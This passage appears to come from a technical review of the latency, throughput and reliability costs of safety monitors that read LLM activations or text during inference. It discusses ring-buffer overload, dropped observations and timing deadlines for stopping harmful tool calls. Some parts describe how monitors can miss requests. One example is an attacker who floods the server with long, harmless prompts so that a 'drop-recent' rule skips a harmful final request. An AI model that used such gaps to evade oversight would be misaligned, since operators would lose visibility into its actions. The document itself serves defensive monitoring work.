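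Monitors may also have to share the PCIe link with KV cache transfers. Many operators move parts of the cache to host memory when the GPU runs out of space. In vLLM's tests of single requests on an H100, loading the cache from host memory produced the first token 2 to 22 times faster than recomputing it, which makes the technique attractive for agents with long contexts. Meng, Lee and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference with KV Offloading*, found that transfers accounted for 99 percent of the latency in this kind of serving. PCIe carries data in both directions at once, so a monitor's exports compete directly with saving the cache to the host, which uses the same direction, but loading it back onto the GPU interferes little with them.

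### When the ring is full

Every stage of the pipeline has limited space. If the database slows down, the queue in front of it fills, then the pinned memory, then the ring on the GPU. At that point the model can't store its next capture and has to wait. When a slow consumer slows the producer in this way, it is called backpressure.

To test overload, Yu and colleagues ran only prefill, which produces activations fastest. A small set of hooks stayed within the link's capacity and added 13 to 32 percent to the running time. With all 325 hooks active, the overhead rose to between 575 and 726 percent, so a job took roughly seven to eight times as long as without monitoring. PyTorch's synchronous forward hooks had an overhead of 807 percent, so the asynchronous design kept little of its advantage under sustained overload. Larger rings delayed the slowdown but did not prevent it.

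Those 325 hooks included attention patterns, which have one entry for each pair of tokens and so grow with the square of the prompt length. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, a 1,000-token prompt produces about 2 GB of attention patterns, enough to fill the ring, but only 0.26 GB of residual stream activations. Few safety monitors need full attention patterns, so the experiment shows the effects of overload but not how often a typical monitor would cause it.

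A bigger ring also leaves less memory for the model. On an 80 GB H100, Yu and colleagues could run 124 requests at once on a compiled 14-billion-parameter model without monitoring, and 116 with DMI-Lib and its 2 GB ring.

An unbounded queue avoids stalls by growing in host memory, but the consumer still has to work through the backlog. Suppose an agent's context has dropped out of the cache and the engine must process all 116,000 tokens of the median Codex step again. At the prefill rate above, this takes about 5 seconds and produces 31 GB of activations from all layers. A consumer that handles 2 GB/s is then 21 GB behind, and the score for the last token arrives about 10 seconds late. The median tool finishes in 0.3 seconds, so the monitor would often score a tool call only after it has run. A few such requests in a row could also exhaust the host's memory.

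DMI-Lib uses a bounded ring and gives operators two ways to reduce the load on it. One is to switch off hooks before a run. With different sets of hooks enabled, overhead stayed between 0.4 and 16.9 percent, compared with 28 to 300 percent for PyTorch hooks. This is the easiest option to reason about, because the operator knows in advance which signals will be missing for every request.

If the remaining hooks still produce too much data, the default completeness policy empties the ring before the next forward pass, which makes the model wait. The best-effort policy keeps the model running and stops capturing some of the requests. In the overload test, best-effort dropping cut the overhead from 692 to 55.8 percent. A job still took more than one and a half times as long as without monitoring, although Yu and colleagues describe this policy as leaving inference unaffected.

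Operators can also sample individual tokens, an option mentioned in Yu, Xiong and colleagues' earlier outline of the system, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Deep Model Inspection*. Sampling every tenth token may be enough for a probe that averages over a long text, but in a shell command the monitor could skip the one token that makes a harmless deletion disastrous.

### Threads, processes and crashes

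The consumer can run as a thread inside one of the engine's processes or as a separate process. DMI-Lib uses threads, and each GPU's worker process has its own ring and drain thread. Threads share memory, so they can pass tensors to each other with little overhead. But a memory error in one thread can crash the whole process, including the model.

T3, the monitor in *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), reads text instead of activations. It uses three small embedding models to turn the text generated so far into vectors, and flags text whose vectors are too far from those of a collection of safe examples.

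The version of vLLM that Ganguly and colleagues used has three kinds of process. The main process receives requests and returns responses, the engine core decides which requests to run together, and the workers run the model on the GPU. T3 runs in the main process, where they replaced the function that turns new tokens into output. Their version also collects the text, scores it in batches and marks unsafe requests for termination. Meanwhile, the workers continue generating.

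According to Ganguly and colleagues, this process isolation prevents failures in the safety component from affecting the stability of inference. It does protect the workers, because an error in the main process can't corrupt their memory, but it protects the service as a whole less well. If T3 crashed the main process, the workers might survive, but nobody would receive their output. In the published code, the new function also waits for T3's predictions before it builds any output for that round, so a classifier that hung would hold up text for every user whose request was in the round, including those whose text T3 was not checking. A separate monitoring process would protect users better, but the engine would have to send it the text and have a rule for what to do when no result comes back.

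Separate processes can still compete for the same GPU. T3's embedding models shared an Nvidia H200 with the monitored model. Their kernels could run at the same time if a service for sharing the GPU was enabled; otherwise, the processes alternated time slices. With a check about every 20 tokens and batches of 32 requests, T3 increased the time for 500 prompts from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds (1.5 percent), and for 5,000 prompts from 38.0 to 40.3 seconds (6.0 percent).

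These figures may not carry over to a large agent. The monitored model, OPT-125M, has 125 million parameters, far fewer than the 600 million in one of T3's embedding models. Ganguly and colleagues chose a small model because it generates quickly and so gives T3 more text to check. But it also leaves much of the GPU idle, which makes it easy to run the checks alongside it. A large model would need fewer checks per second but leave less GPU capacity for each, and the experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

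T3's batching can also delay checks when load is light. If too few requests are due for a check, the system either postpones it or runs a smaller batch, depending on its settings. During a postponement, the user keeps receiving text. The delay could be longest when only one agent is running, such as at night, even though the GPU has plenty of capacity. An operator can limit the delay by setting a maximum, after which T3 scores whatever it has, but this is somewhat less efficient.

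If the drain thread that empties DMI-Lib's ring stopped while the worker survived, the effect would depend on the overload policy. Under the completeness policy, generation would halt while the model waited for space in the ring. Under the best-effort policy, DMI-Lib would stop capturing requests once the ring filled. The agents would then keep running unmonitored, and latency measurements alone would not reveal the failure.

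Restarting the consumer could mislabel activations, because DMI-Lib matches tensors to request records by their order. If the crash destroyed one tensor but not its record, every later activation could get the wrong label. To avoid this, the operator would have to empty both queues together or add a sequence number to each tensor and record.

Reusing ring space too early could have a similar effect. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact · Inference engine* describes a fix for a ring-shaped cache in SGLang, where reusing a slot that was still needed made the output wrong rather than slow. DMI-Lib frees a descriptor's slot only after the host has read it. Without such a rule, a monitor could compute a normal-looking score from another request's data.

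### A missing score is not a low score

Dropping some observations has little effect on performance data. An operator measuring average response time can lose a fifth of the requests at random and get almost the same result. A safety monitor, however, has to detect individual requests, and data from other requests can't replace one it missed.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. If a monitor has recall $r$ on the requests it observes and observes a share $q$ of the harmful ones, its recall over all harmful requests is

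$$r_{\text{total}} = r \times q$$

A monitor with 90 percent recall that never receives a random fifth of requests catches only 72 percent of the harmful ones. A test on complete data would still show 90 percent recall. If the drops aren't random, the monitor can observe a far smaller share of harmful requests than of all requests.

DMI-Lib's built-in "drop-recent" rule stops observing the requests that joined the batch last. Yu and colleagues chose it because older requests will probably finish soon, so the system collects as many complete records as possible. That makes sense for research but is poor for safety. Each agent step is a new request, so the rule would drop the steps that had just begun, along with the tool results they had just received. An attacker could also exploit it by flooding the server with long, harmless prompts and sending the harmful request last.

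The other built-in rule, "keep-by-pattern", lets the operator decide which requests to keep. An operator could give priority to agents that can change production systems or move money, and the lowest priority to agents that only read public documents. The pattern can match the request's identifier or the beginning of its prompt. The identifier is safer if the operator assigns it, because whoever writes the prompt could otherwise influence whether the monitor sees the request.

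Random sampling is harder to evade, since an attacker can't predict which steps the monitor will read. It works better for repeated harms than for isolated ones. A monitor that reads a random 10 percent of steps will miss a single harmful step, such as deleting a database, 90 percent of the time. If an agent misbehaves in 20 separate steps, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 percent.

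Whatever the rule, the worst outcome is that an unobserved request looks harmless in the record. This happens easily if a program starts every request with a score of zero and only ever raises it, because a request that the monitor never processed keeps that zero. The record therefore needs a separate value for "not scored".

The system has to count dropped observations for each request and, for an agent, for each session too, because a later step may carry out something the agent prepared in a step nobody observed. A daily total, such as 0.5 percent of observations dropped, doesn't show which tool call to hold or which trajectory to review. DMI-Lib's host already lists the requests to capture before each step, so it would only have to save that list.

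### What the remedies cost

The most effective remedy is to score activations on the GPU, as Zhang and colleagues do in LMSM. In the example above, this reduces the stream leaving the GPU to 96 kB/s, too little to realistically overload the link. A linear probe on one layer also adds little computation, about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token compared with about 16 billion for the 8-billion-parameter model.

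The method doesn't keep the activations, so investigators can't examine them after an incident, and operators can't rescore old traffic with a better probe. It also works only with monitors small enough to run inside the forward pass, where any delay affects every request in the batch, and T3's three embedding models would be far too large.

An operator could combine the two approaches by sending scores for all requests and activations only for suspicious ones. The system could keep activations in the ring until the score is ready and export them only if the score is high. If the ring holds one layer, 2 GB is enough for the last 10 seconds of prefill at the rate above. The system would still lose the activations of any harmful request that the probe scored low, and those would be the most useful for improving the probe.

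For monitors that need the activations on the host, the operator can reserve part of the ring and of the link for high-risk agents, so that this capacity stays available however busy the server is. The reserved share sits idle when no such agent is running, and it takes up GPU memory that could otherwise hold cached text.

Reservations can also block each other. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact · KV-cache layer* describes this in software that loads cached context onto the GPU. Each request had to reserve space for its entire context before it started loading, and eventually all the space was held by requests still waiting for more. With 32 requests at a time, the system deadlocked after 28 had finished. When requests reserved space one piece at a time, all 120 in the test finished. A monitor that reserved ring space for whole agent contexts could deadlock in the same way.

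Recording missed observations is the remedy that needs the fewest resources, at a few bytes per request, but the operator still has to decide what to do about the misses. A release gate can refuse output when a required check is missing. If the agent has already acted, the operator can rerun the model on the saved text and score it afterwards. For a median Codex step with nothing in the cache, this would take about 5 seconds of GPU time at the prefill rate above. A server that dropped observations because it was overloaded would have to do this extra processing later for every step it missed.

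## How much latency monitoring adds on GPUs

Even when the queue keeps up, a monitor that reads activations can slow an agent in several ways. It can delay the first token (added TTFT) and every later token (added TPOT). It can reduce the number of tokens the server produces per second, so that only part of the original throughput remains. It can also occupy GPU memory that would otherwise hold more requests. For a model call that writes $n$ tokens, the added latency is

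$$\Delta L = \Delta\text{TTFT} + (n-1)\,\Delta\text{TPOT}$$

Some researchers report latency and others throughput, so comparing their results requires a conversion.

### From latency to throughput and back

Suppose a server needs $T_0$ seconds for a fixed amount of work without a monitor and $T_1$ seconds with one. The overhead $o$ and the retained throughput $r$ are

$$o = \frac{T_1}{T_0} - 1, \qquad r = \frac{T_0}{T_1} = \frac{1}{1+o}$$

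When the overhead is small, the percentage of throughput lost is close to the percentage of time added. A server that keeps 96.4 percent of its throughput needs 3.7 percent more time to do the same work. The two percentages move further apart as the overhead grows. A server that keeps 35 to 49 percent of its throughput takes 2.0 to 2.9 times as long, and one that keeps 17 to 22 percent takes 4.5 to 5.9 times as long.

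"Overhead" can mean added time or lost throughput, so the figure can mislead if the term isn't defined. Yu and colleagues report an overhead of 34.0 to 59.8 percent for PyTorch's forward hooks in offline tests. The work takes about 1.3 to 1.6 times as long if that means added time, and 1.5 to 2.5 times as long if it means lost throughput. They probably mean added time, because other overheads in the same paper exceed 100 percent and a server can't lose more than all of its throughput.

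The conversion also assumes that the server always has work waiting. A server with spare capacity completes as many requests as arrive, with or without a monitor, so only latency changes. Near full load, a small loss of capacity can greatly increase latency. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and the server handles them one at a time, the average time from arrival to completion is $1/(\mu - \lambda)$, with $\mu$ the capacity and $\lambda$ the arrival rate. If a server that can handle 10 requests per second loses 3.6 percent of that capacity to a monitor, the average time rises by 8 percent at 5 arrivals per second and by 56 percent, from 1 second to 1.56, at 9 arrivals per second. A batching engine doesn't follow this formula exactly, but its latency is also sensitive to small losses of capacity near full load.

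Third, throughput doesn't measure how long the system withholds a finished token. LMSM keeps nearly all of the server's throughput, but its release gate holds the whole response until generation ends, so a user can't read the text as it is generated. This delay matters less for an agent's tool call, since the software can't execute a call until it is complete.

### What the tests found

Two of the systems measured here have not been described yet. Both compute a score from activations for every token or every step. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with about 16 million parameters that checks each token before the user sees it. For every token, a small router selects four of the model's layers to read, and recurrent networks combine those readings with evidence from earlier tokens.

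Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, built DART, which scores an agent each time new context arrives, such as a tool result. It reads the last token's activation at one layer and measures how far the agent has moved along a direction associated with harm since its system prompt:

$$A_t = (h_{t+1} - h_0)^\top u$$

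Here $h_0$ is the activation after the system prompt, $h_{t+1}$ is the latest activation, and $u$ is the direction. The score equals the sum of the movements in between, so each update takes a single dot product regardless of session length.

| Monitor | Model | GPU and engine | What is captured | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib, offline | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B | H100, Hugging Face | 7 tensors per layer | No capture | +0.4 to 6.8% |
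| PyTorch hooks, offline | The same | H100, Hugging Face | The same | No capture | +34.0 to 59.8% |
| DMI-Lib, online | The same | H100, vLLM 0.17 | Hidden states of every layer | No capture | About +6% latency on average |
| vLLM Hook, version 0 | The same | H100, vLLM | Hidden states of every layer | TTFT 12–34 ms | TTFT 152–252 ms |
| LMSM | Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B | H100, vLLM 0.19 | One layer, scored on the GPU | vLLM's default settings | At least 96.4% of throughput kept |
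| LMSM policy with a Python hook | Qwen3-4B | H100, vLLM in eager mode | One layer | vLLM's default settings | 35–49% kept |
| LMSM features scored on the host | Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B | H100, vLLM | One layer | vLLM's default settings | 22% and 17% kept |
| ProbeX tap | Llama or Qwen, 7 to 70 billion parameters | A100 or H100, vLLM and SGLang | One layer | CUDA graphs on | About 0% added TPOT |
| Forced eager execution | The same | The same | One layer | CUDA graphs on | TPOT +194% (vLLM), +76% (SGLang) |
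| ADTGuard | Qwen3-8B | A800 | 4 layers per token | 19.32 s per request | 21.71 s (+12.4%) |
| DART | Six models, 8 to 32 billion parameters | MLX, 8-bit weights | Last token at one layer | No monitor | +0.14 to 0.56 s per step |

Across these systems, monitors that record the capture inside the CUDA graph add a few percent to the running time. Monitors that force eager execution or make the model wait for the host often double or triple it, and sometimes increase it even more.

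DMI-Lib's average overhead was 1.9 percent when it captured one hidden state per layer plus two tensors at the end of the model. With seven hooks per layer, or more than six times as many hooks in total, it rose only to 3.6 percent. The best alternative for the smaller set of hooks was a hand-written generation loop in Hugging Face's library, which averaged 29.1 percent. NNsight, a Python library for inspecting models, averaged 39.1 percent on the smaller set and 62.3 percent on the larger one.

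In the online tests, Yu and colleagues sent requests at random intervals, at average rates from 1 to 256 per second. Up to 16 requests per second, DMI-Lib added less than 10 percent to the median TPOT of all three models. Llama-3.1-8B's, for example, rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. The old version of vLLM Hook multiplied TPOT by 5 to 8 even at the lowest rate. A debugging feature in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving engine, gave a TPOT of 9.3 milliseconds for Qwen3-4B, compared with 4.5 for unmonitored vLLM. Its TTFT also worsened at a much lower request rate than DMI-Lib's, as one would expect of a server with less spare capacity.

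The offline figures slightly understate DMI-Lib's overhead because its database ran on a file system held in memory. In a separate test with Qwen3-4B, a run took 384.1 seconds without the database, 389.1 seconds with the database in memory and 402.7 seconds with it on disk. For an operator who wants to keep the activations, runs would therefore take about 3.5 percent longer than in the main tests.

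### Two separate causes of delay

Yu and colleagues removed parts of DMI-Lib to measure how they affect latency. They tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, apparently on a workstation with RTX 4090 GPUs, timing one prefill step for 64 prompts of 128 tokens, followed by ten decode steps. The full system added 1.36 percent to prefill latency and 5.05 percent to decode latency. When Python callbacks replaced the ring buffer and the capture operator that fills it, the overhead rose to 21.63 percent for prefill and 63.67 percent for decode.

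They also divided each overhead into extra computation time and transfer time. In decode, transfer accounts for about 3.4 percentage points with or without the ring buffer, while extra computation falls from 60.3 points without it to 1.7 with it. The advantage in decode therefore comes almost entirely from preserving the fast execution path, including the CUDA graphs.

Results for two other methods in the same test help to separate the causes further. Hugging Face's built-in option for returning hidden states barely disturbs the computation, but it copies the data synchronously, so the model waits for each transfer. It added 106.2 percent to prefill latency but only 11.3 percent to decode latency. A prefill step in this test produced activations for 128 times as many tokens as a decode step, so it had far more data to copy. PyTorch's forward hooks, which both disrupt the computation and copy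 synchronously, added 114.4 percent to prefill latency and 116.7 percent to decode latency.

Synchronous copying thus adds latency mostly in prefill, while losing the CUDA graphs adds it mostly in decode. Losing the graphs is the more serious problem for a typical agent. The median Codex step has so little new input that an engine can process it in one or a few forward passes, but it needs nearly 200 decode passes, and each one is slower without a graph.

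The 5.05 percent figure for decode is probably somewhat high for longer outputs. Yu and colleagues timed the last of the ten decode steps and included the wait for the remaining transfers, which in a real response occurs once rather than at every token.

*ProbeX* provides an independent check on the slowdown from losing the graphs, although its figures come from one developer's repository. Forcing eager execution in vLLM raised TPOT by 194 percent with one request at a time, which leaves 34 percent of the token rate. That is close to the 35 percent Zhang and colleagues measured on the same engine at the worst point in their tests of a Python hook. In SGLang, TPOT rose by 76 percent, which cuts the token rate by 43 percent.

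ProbeX's "about 0%" overhead for its graph-compatible tap is best understood as too small to measure. Some of Zhang and colleagues' runs with LMSM reached slightly more than 100 percent of native throughput. A monitor can't speed up a model, so this reflects normal variation between runs, and differences of a fraction of a percent mean little.

### Where the score is computed

A monitor can still slow the server after the Python hook is removed if it needs the host to compute each score. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, two interpretability tools that rewrite activations as combinations of a large number of features, many of which respond to a single concept. The policy uses only 15 of their transcoder's 163,840 features, and LMSM computes just those 15 on the GPU. When the host evaluated the features instead, with 128 requests at a time, the server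 kept only 22 percent of its throughput with the transcoder and 17 percent with the sparse autoencoder. The host had to wait for the GPU for each feature value that a rule used.

Part of this loss occurs before the monitor scores anything. Host evaluation in LMSM requires the operator to turn off four of vLLM's default features: asynchronous scheduling, the background engine process, prefix caching and chunked prefill. On Qwen3-4B, turning them off reduced throughput by 15 to 19 percent, even with no monitor running. The probe policies kept 97.9 to 99.5 percent of this slower server's throughput. Reporting only the second figure would leave out the larger loss from turning off the features.

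Agents would probably lose much more, because they rely heavily on prefix caching, while the single-turn requests in this test had little earlier context to reuse.

The same paper also compares the latency added by reading activations with that added by a separate guard model. On 128 responses, a policy with probes on one layer added 3.7 percent to the running time. Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, added 9.6 percent when it checked each finished response. Running both added only 10.2 percent, because the probes had already replaced 52 of the responses with a short fixed refusal that Llama Guard could process quickly. Three-quarters of the requests came from safety benchmarks, so normal traffic would contain far fewer refusals and the saving would be smaller.

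A small detector can still be slow. ADTGuard has 15.6 million parameters, about 0.2 percent as many as the model it monitors, but it adds 12.4 percent to the running time. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 31 MB, which an A800 can read from memory in about 0.02 milliseconds. Wei and colleagues measured 2.33 milliseconds per token. The rest of that time probably goes into the many small operations that the detector performs one after another, since each takes a fixed time to launch and gives the GPU little work. LMSM avoids much of this delay by evaluating a whole policy in a single GPU kernel.

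DART's computation is too small to explain most of its delay. A dot product between two vectors of a few thousand numbers takes a tiny fraction of a millisecond, but Wang and colleagues report 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per monitored step. The rest of the time may go into obtaining the activation, in which case an engine that exposed the activation it had already computed might reduce the delay to almost nothing. DART still adds far less delay than using other models to simulate what the agent might do next. Wang and colleagues approximated such a defence with a 4-billion-parameter model and measured 6.7 seconds per step, longer than the 3.9 seconds their 8-billion-parameter agent needed for the step itself.

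### Why larger models hide the cost

LMSM's relative overhead fell as the model grew. With 32 requests at a time, it kept 96.4 percent of throughput on Qwen3-4B and 98.6 to 99.4 percent on the 8B, 14B and 32B versions. The policies on the larger models had made-up parameters because Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure only their overhead. On Qwen3-4B, a made-up policy and a trained one differed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

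The explanation is that LMSM does nearly the same work per step whatever the size of the model. If the forward pass takes time $T$ and the monitor adds a constant $c$, the retained throughput is

$$r = \frac{T}{T + c}$$

For Qwen3-4B, $r = 0.964$ gives $c = 0.037\,T$. A model with eight times as many parameters takes roughly eight times as long per forward pass, so the same $c$ would be about 0.5 percent of its $T$, and the server would keep 99.5 percent of its throughput. That is close to the upper end of the range Zhang and colleagues measured.

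Relative overhead falls less with model size when a monitor exports every layer, because a larger model also produces more data. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of width 5,120, while Qwen3-4B has 36 layers of width 2,560. The larger model therefore produces about 3.6 times as much hidden-state data per token but does about eight times as much computation in the forward pass, so the relative overhead would fall by a little more than half.

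Eager execution should also slow large models and large batches relatively less. Much of the slowdown comes from the time the host needs to launch each operation, and the GPU can hide that delay if every operation keeps it busy for long enough. Consistent with this, ProbeX reports that the penalty is worst at low batch sizes. An operator who tests a Python hook on a small model with one request at a time may therefore see close to the worst-case slowdown.

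### Memory taken from the batch

Latency per step doesn't include the requests that no longer fit in memory. When DMI-Lib's 2 GB ring buffer cut the largest batch for a compiled Qwen3-14B from 124 to 116 requests, each step also took 3.7 percent longer. Throughput is proportional to the batch size divided by the time per step, so at full capacity the server retains

$$\frac{116}{124} \times \frac{1}{1.037} \approx 0.90$$

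With monitoring on, a full server loses about 10 percent of its maximum throughput, even though the latency overhead is below 4 percent, because the monitor also takes up memory that could hold eight more requests. In eager mode, the batch shrank only from 183 to 180 and each step took 3.5 percent longer, so throughput fell by about 5 percent. The memory use matters only when the server is full, so it would have no noticeable effect with 50 requests running.

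The effect looks different for agents with long contexts. Qwen3-14B needs 160 KiB of cache for the keys and values of each token, so the 2 GB ring buffer takes the space of about 12,000 tokens. That is about ten of the test's 1,250-token requests, which roughly matches the drop of eight. The median Codex step has a context of about 116,000 tokens, so the same buffer would displace only about a tenth of one session. But few such sessions fit on a GPU, and a server with room for exactly four would have to drop one or evict part of the cache.

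A monitor that scores on the GPU needs far less space. At Qwen3-4B's width, a buffer for one layer's activations from 8,192 tokens takes up 42 MB.

### Why these figures don't form a ranking

The overhead figures in the table's last column differ mostly because the tests differed, so they are a poor basis for choosing a monitor.

The systems do different amounts of work. DMI-Lib exports up to 280 tensors per forward pass to the host, where other software can analyse them later. LMSM reads one layer and keeps only the resulting scores. ProbeX's figure covers only extraction, while ADTGuard's includes the complete detector.

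The batch sizes also differ. Wei and colleagues ran one request at a time, as did ProbeX's developer for the headline figures. LMSM's tests used batches of 1, 32 or 128 requests. In DMI-Lib's online tests, the batch size varied because requests arrived at random. A fixed delay per step slows small batches proportionally more, whereas the time needed to export data grows with each request in the batch.

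The percentage overhead can depend even more on how fast the model runs without monitoring. Wei and colleagues' unmonitored model took 19.32 seconds to process a 1,000-token prompt and write 1,024 tokens, or almost 19 milliseconds per token. Yu and colleagues' unmonitored Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, took 7.0 milliseconds per token in vLLM on a faster GPU. If ADTGuard added the same 2.33 milliseconds there, its overhead would be 33 percent instead of 12.4 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, because the detector would also run faster on that GPU. DMI-Lib's offline overhead could likewise be a larger percentage on a dedicated serving engine, since its baseline was Hugging Face's library.

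Software versions also change the results. The tests of DMI-Lib and LMSM used different versions of vLLM, and the figures for vLLM Hook are from its old design.

An operator choosing a monitor should therefore measure each candidate on the production server, with the production settings as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues' procedure is a good model. They compared LMSM with unmonitored vLLM in the same session, alternated the order of the runs, let the GPU sit idle for 20 seconds before each configuration and checked that no other job was using it. Every request generated exactly 256 tokens, and the policy computed its decisions without acting on them. Otherwise, a policy that stopped many responses early could appear to make the server faster.

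### The delay in an agent session

The median Codex step gives a rough idea of what these overheads would mean for an agent. Its TTFT is 3.1 seconds, and the remaining 183 tokens take another 3.0 seconds. The last column is based on 8.8 model calls, the average per user request in the study by Zhu and colleagues.

| Overhead applied | Added per step | Added per request |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib's ablation (1.36% prefill, 5.05% decode) | 0.19 s | 1.7 s |
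| ADTGuard (2.33 ms per token) | 0.43 s | 3.8 s |
| DART (0.14 to 0.56 s per step) | 0.14–0.56 s | 1.2–4.9 s |
| Forced eager execution in vLLM (TPOT +194%) | 5.8 s | 51 s |

The average request in that study took 4.3 minutes. The first three monitors would lengthen it by at most about 2 percent, which few people would notice, while eager execution would lengthen it by about 20 percent.

These are only estimates, because they combine medians with averages and apply results from small models to a commercial service. They are probably too high for monitors whose overhead is reported as a percentage. The model behind Codex is presumably much larger than the models tested, and part of the 3.1 seconds is spent in queues and on the network, which a monitor on the GPU doesn't slow down.

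### Conditions the tests leave out

For anyone running a service, the most important measurement missing from these studies is tail latency, the delay of the slowest few percent of requests. Yu and colleagues report medians for their online tests, Zhang and colleagues report median throughput, and Wei and colleagues average the added time over all tokens. A monitor that froze one model call in a hundred for several seconds would hardly affect any of these figures, but it could still be a nuisance for agents because they make so many calls. With 8.8 calls per request, about 8 percent of requests would include at least one of the slowest 1 percent of calls, rising to 26 percent with 30 calls per request.

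There is also little evidence on large models split across several GPUs. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B on up to four GPUs and measured an overhead of 1.72 to 3.3 percent for DMI-Lib. Going from one GPU to four made the model 2.22 times as fast with DMI-Lib and 2.25 times as fast without it, so monitoring barely affected the benefit of adding GPUs. But a 14-billion-parameter model fits on a single H100. The largest commercial models are spread over many GPUs, often in several machines, and all the GPUs in a machine share its processors and memory. Eight drain threads and eight streams of activations could compete for those resources in ways that a four-GPU test doesn't show. ProbeX's developer included a 70-billion-parameter model but reports the headline overheads without specifying which model they are for.

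Speculative decoding could raise or lower the latency that monitoring adds. The main model checks several proposed tokens in one forward pass, so a fixed delay per pass would be spread over all the tokens it accepts. But the pass also produces activations for tokens it rejects, so a monitor that exports activations would move data for text that never appears. A monitor that keeps a running score would also have to undo the contribution of every rejected token. LMSM doesn't support speculative decoding and won't start when it is on.

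Long agent sessions are just as far from the test conditions. Prompts averaged 211 and 247 tokens in Yu and colleagues' offline tests, and Wei and colleagues' longest prompt had 2,048. Within that range, ADTGuard's overhead stayed between 2.31 and 2.35 milliseconds per token. A context of 116,000 tokens is more than fifty times longer than the longest of these prompts. It slows each decode step, because the model reads all the stored keys and values, so a monitor that adds a fixed time per token should slow decoding by a smaller percentage. It also leaves less free memory and makes recomputing the context much slower. ADTGuard, for example, initializes its detector by averaging the activations of every prompt token over all layers. In an agent session, most of those tokens come from the prefix cache, so their activations would be missing unless the detector had saved its own summary from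 an earlier step.

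## When a verdict arrives early enough to prevent harm

A monitor that adds almost no latency can still deliver its verdict too late. If the agent doesn't wait for the verdict, the monitor prevents harm only when

$$t_{\text{capture}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{score}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{effect}} - t_{\text{reveal}}$$

The left side is the sum of the monitor's delays: capturing the signal, waiting in the queue, scoring, and delivering a stop signal to software that can halt the action. The right side is the time from the first token that reveals the harm to the moment the effect becomes irreversible.

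### The deadline for one tool call

Suppose an agent writes a 60-token shell command that uploads a file of customer records to an outside server. Suppose also that the server's address, the revealing part, appears at token 40, and that the records start to leave the machine 100 milliseconds after the command is complete. At 7 milliseconds per token, the speed of Llama-3.1-8B in the vLLM tests above, the last 20 tokens take 140 milliseconds. A monitor therefore has 240 milliseconds after the address appears to stop the command before any records leave.

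| Monitor | Capture | Queue | Scoring | Stop signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 7 ms | 0 | Under 1 ms | 5 ms | 227 ms to spare |
| Model judge | 0 | 0 | 1,200 ms | 5 ms | 965 ms late |
| Probe behind a 10-second backlog | 7 ms | 10,000 ms | Under 1 ms | 5 ms | 9.8 s late |

The probe's capture time is one decode step, because the model computes a token's activation in the forward pass after the one that generates the token. The 5 milliseconds for the stop signal are an allowance. LMSM doesn't need a separate signal, because its GPU code can end the generation by forcing the end-of-sequence token.

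The judge is a second language model that takes 1.2 seconds to answer. Even if the first token revealed the upload, the window would grow to only 513 milliseconds, and the judge would answer too late. The judge would be fast enough for a tool that acts slowly, such as a deployment that spends two minutes building the software first.

A backlog much shorter than 10 seconds would also make the probe late, because it can wait at most 227 milliseconds in the queue. If the consumer handles 2 GB/s, a 227-millisecond backlog is 0.45 GB, or the activations of about 1,700 tokens from all 32 layers. That would fill less than a quarter of a 2 GB ring buffer, so the model would not have slowed down and the system would not have dropped anything.

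Faster generation shortens the window too. At 320 tokens per second, the last 20 tokens take 63 milliseconds instead of 140, so an operator who moves an agent to faster hardware has to check again that the monitor's verdict arrives in time.

Where the token that reveals the harm appears can matter more than any of these delays. If the command only runs a script that the agent wrote earlier, a monitor that evaluated the script when it was written had minutes to respond, but one that reads only the current call has no evidence of harm until the records are being sent out.

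### Four ways to combine checking with generation

An operator who doesn't want to rely on the verdict arriving first can make the text or the action wait for it. The table compares four arrangements for the same upload, using two monitors. One is a text guard that takes 36 milliseconds for each chunk of ten tokens, and the other is the judge, which takes 1.2 seconds. The command has six chunks.

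| Arrangement | Command can start after, with the guard | With the judge | Can it prevent the upload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for every check | 636 ms | 7.6 s | Yes |
| Check one chunk while the model writes the next | 456 ms | 7.3 s | Yes |
| Let generation run, then hold the finished call | 456 ms | 1.6 s | Yes |
| Alert afterwards | 420 ms | 420 ms | Guard: by about 60 ms. Judge: no |

"Yes" applies only if the monitor detects the harm. A slow check delays the command in the first three arrangements and lets it through in the last.

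**Waiting for every check** adds the most delay, and the delay grows with the number of checks. ADTGuard, which examines every token, would add about 140 milliseconds to the 60-token command. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), AWS agents apply a guardrail every 50 characters by default. Operators can increase this interval to make fewer guardrail calls, but the text is then released in larger pieces.

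**Overlapping checks with generation** hides most of that delay. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard based on a 4-billion-parameter language model. Each time the monitored model completes a sentence in a hidden buffer, the guard reads the user's request and the response so far while the model writes the next sentence. The user sees a sentence only after the guard has cleared it, so the display stays about one sentence behind the model.

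If a response has $N$ chunks, the model takes $c$ to write each one and the guard takes $s$ to check it, the added time is approximately

$$\Delta = s + (N-1)\max(0,\ s-c)$$

As long as the guard is faster than the model, only the last check adds a delay. In the tests, an average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 milliseconds. If the model waited for each check, the checks would add 576 milliseconds. When the guard checks one chunk while the model writes the next, the added time is 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a chunk in 31 milliseconds, slightly faster than the guard can check it, and the added time rises to 102.5 milliseconds, compared with 107 from the formula.

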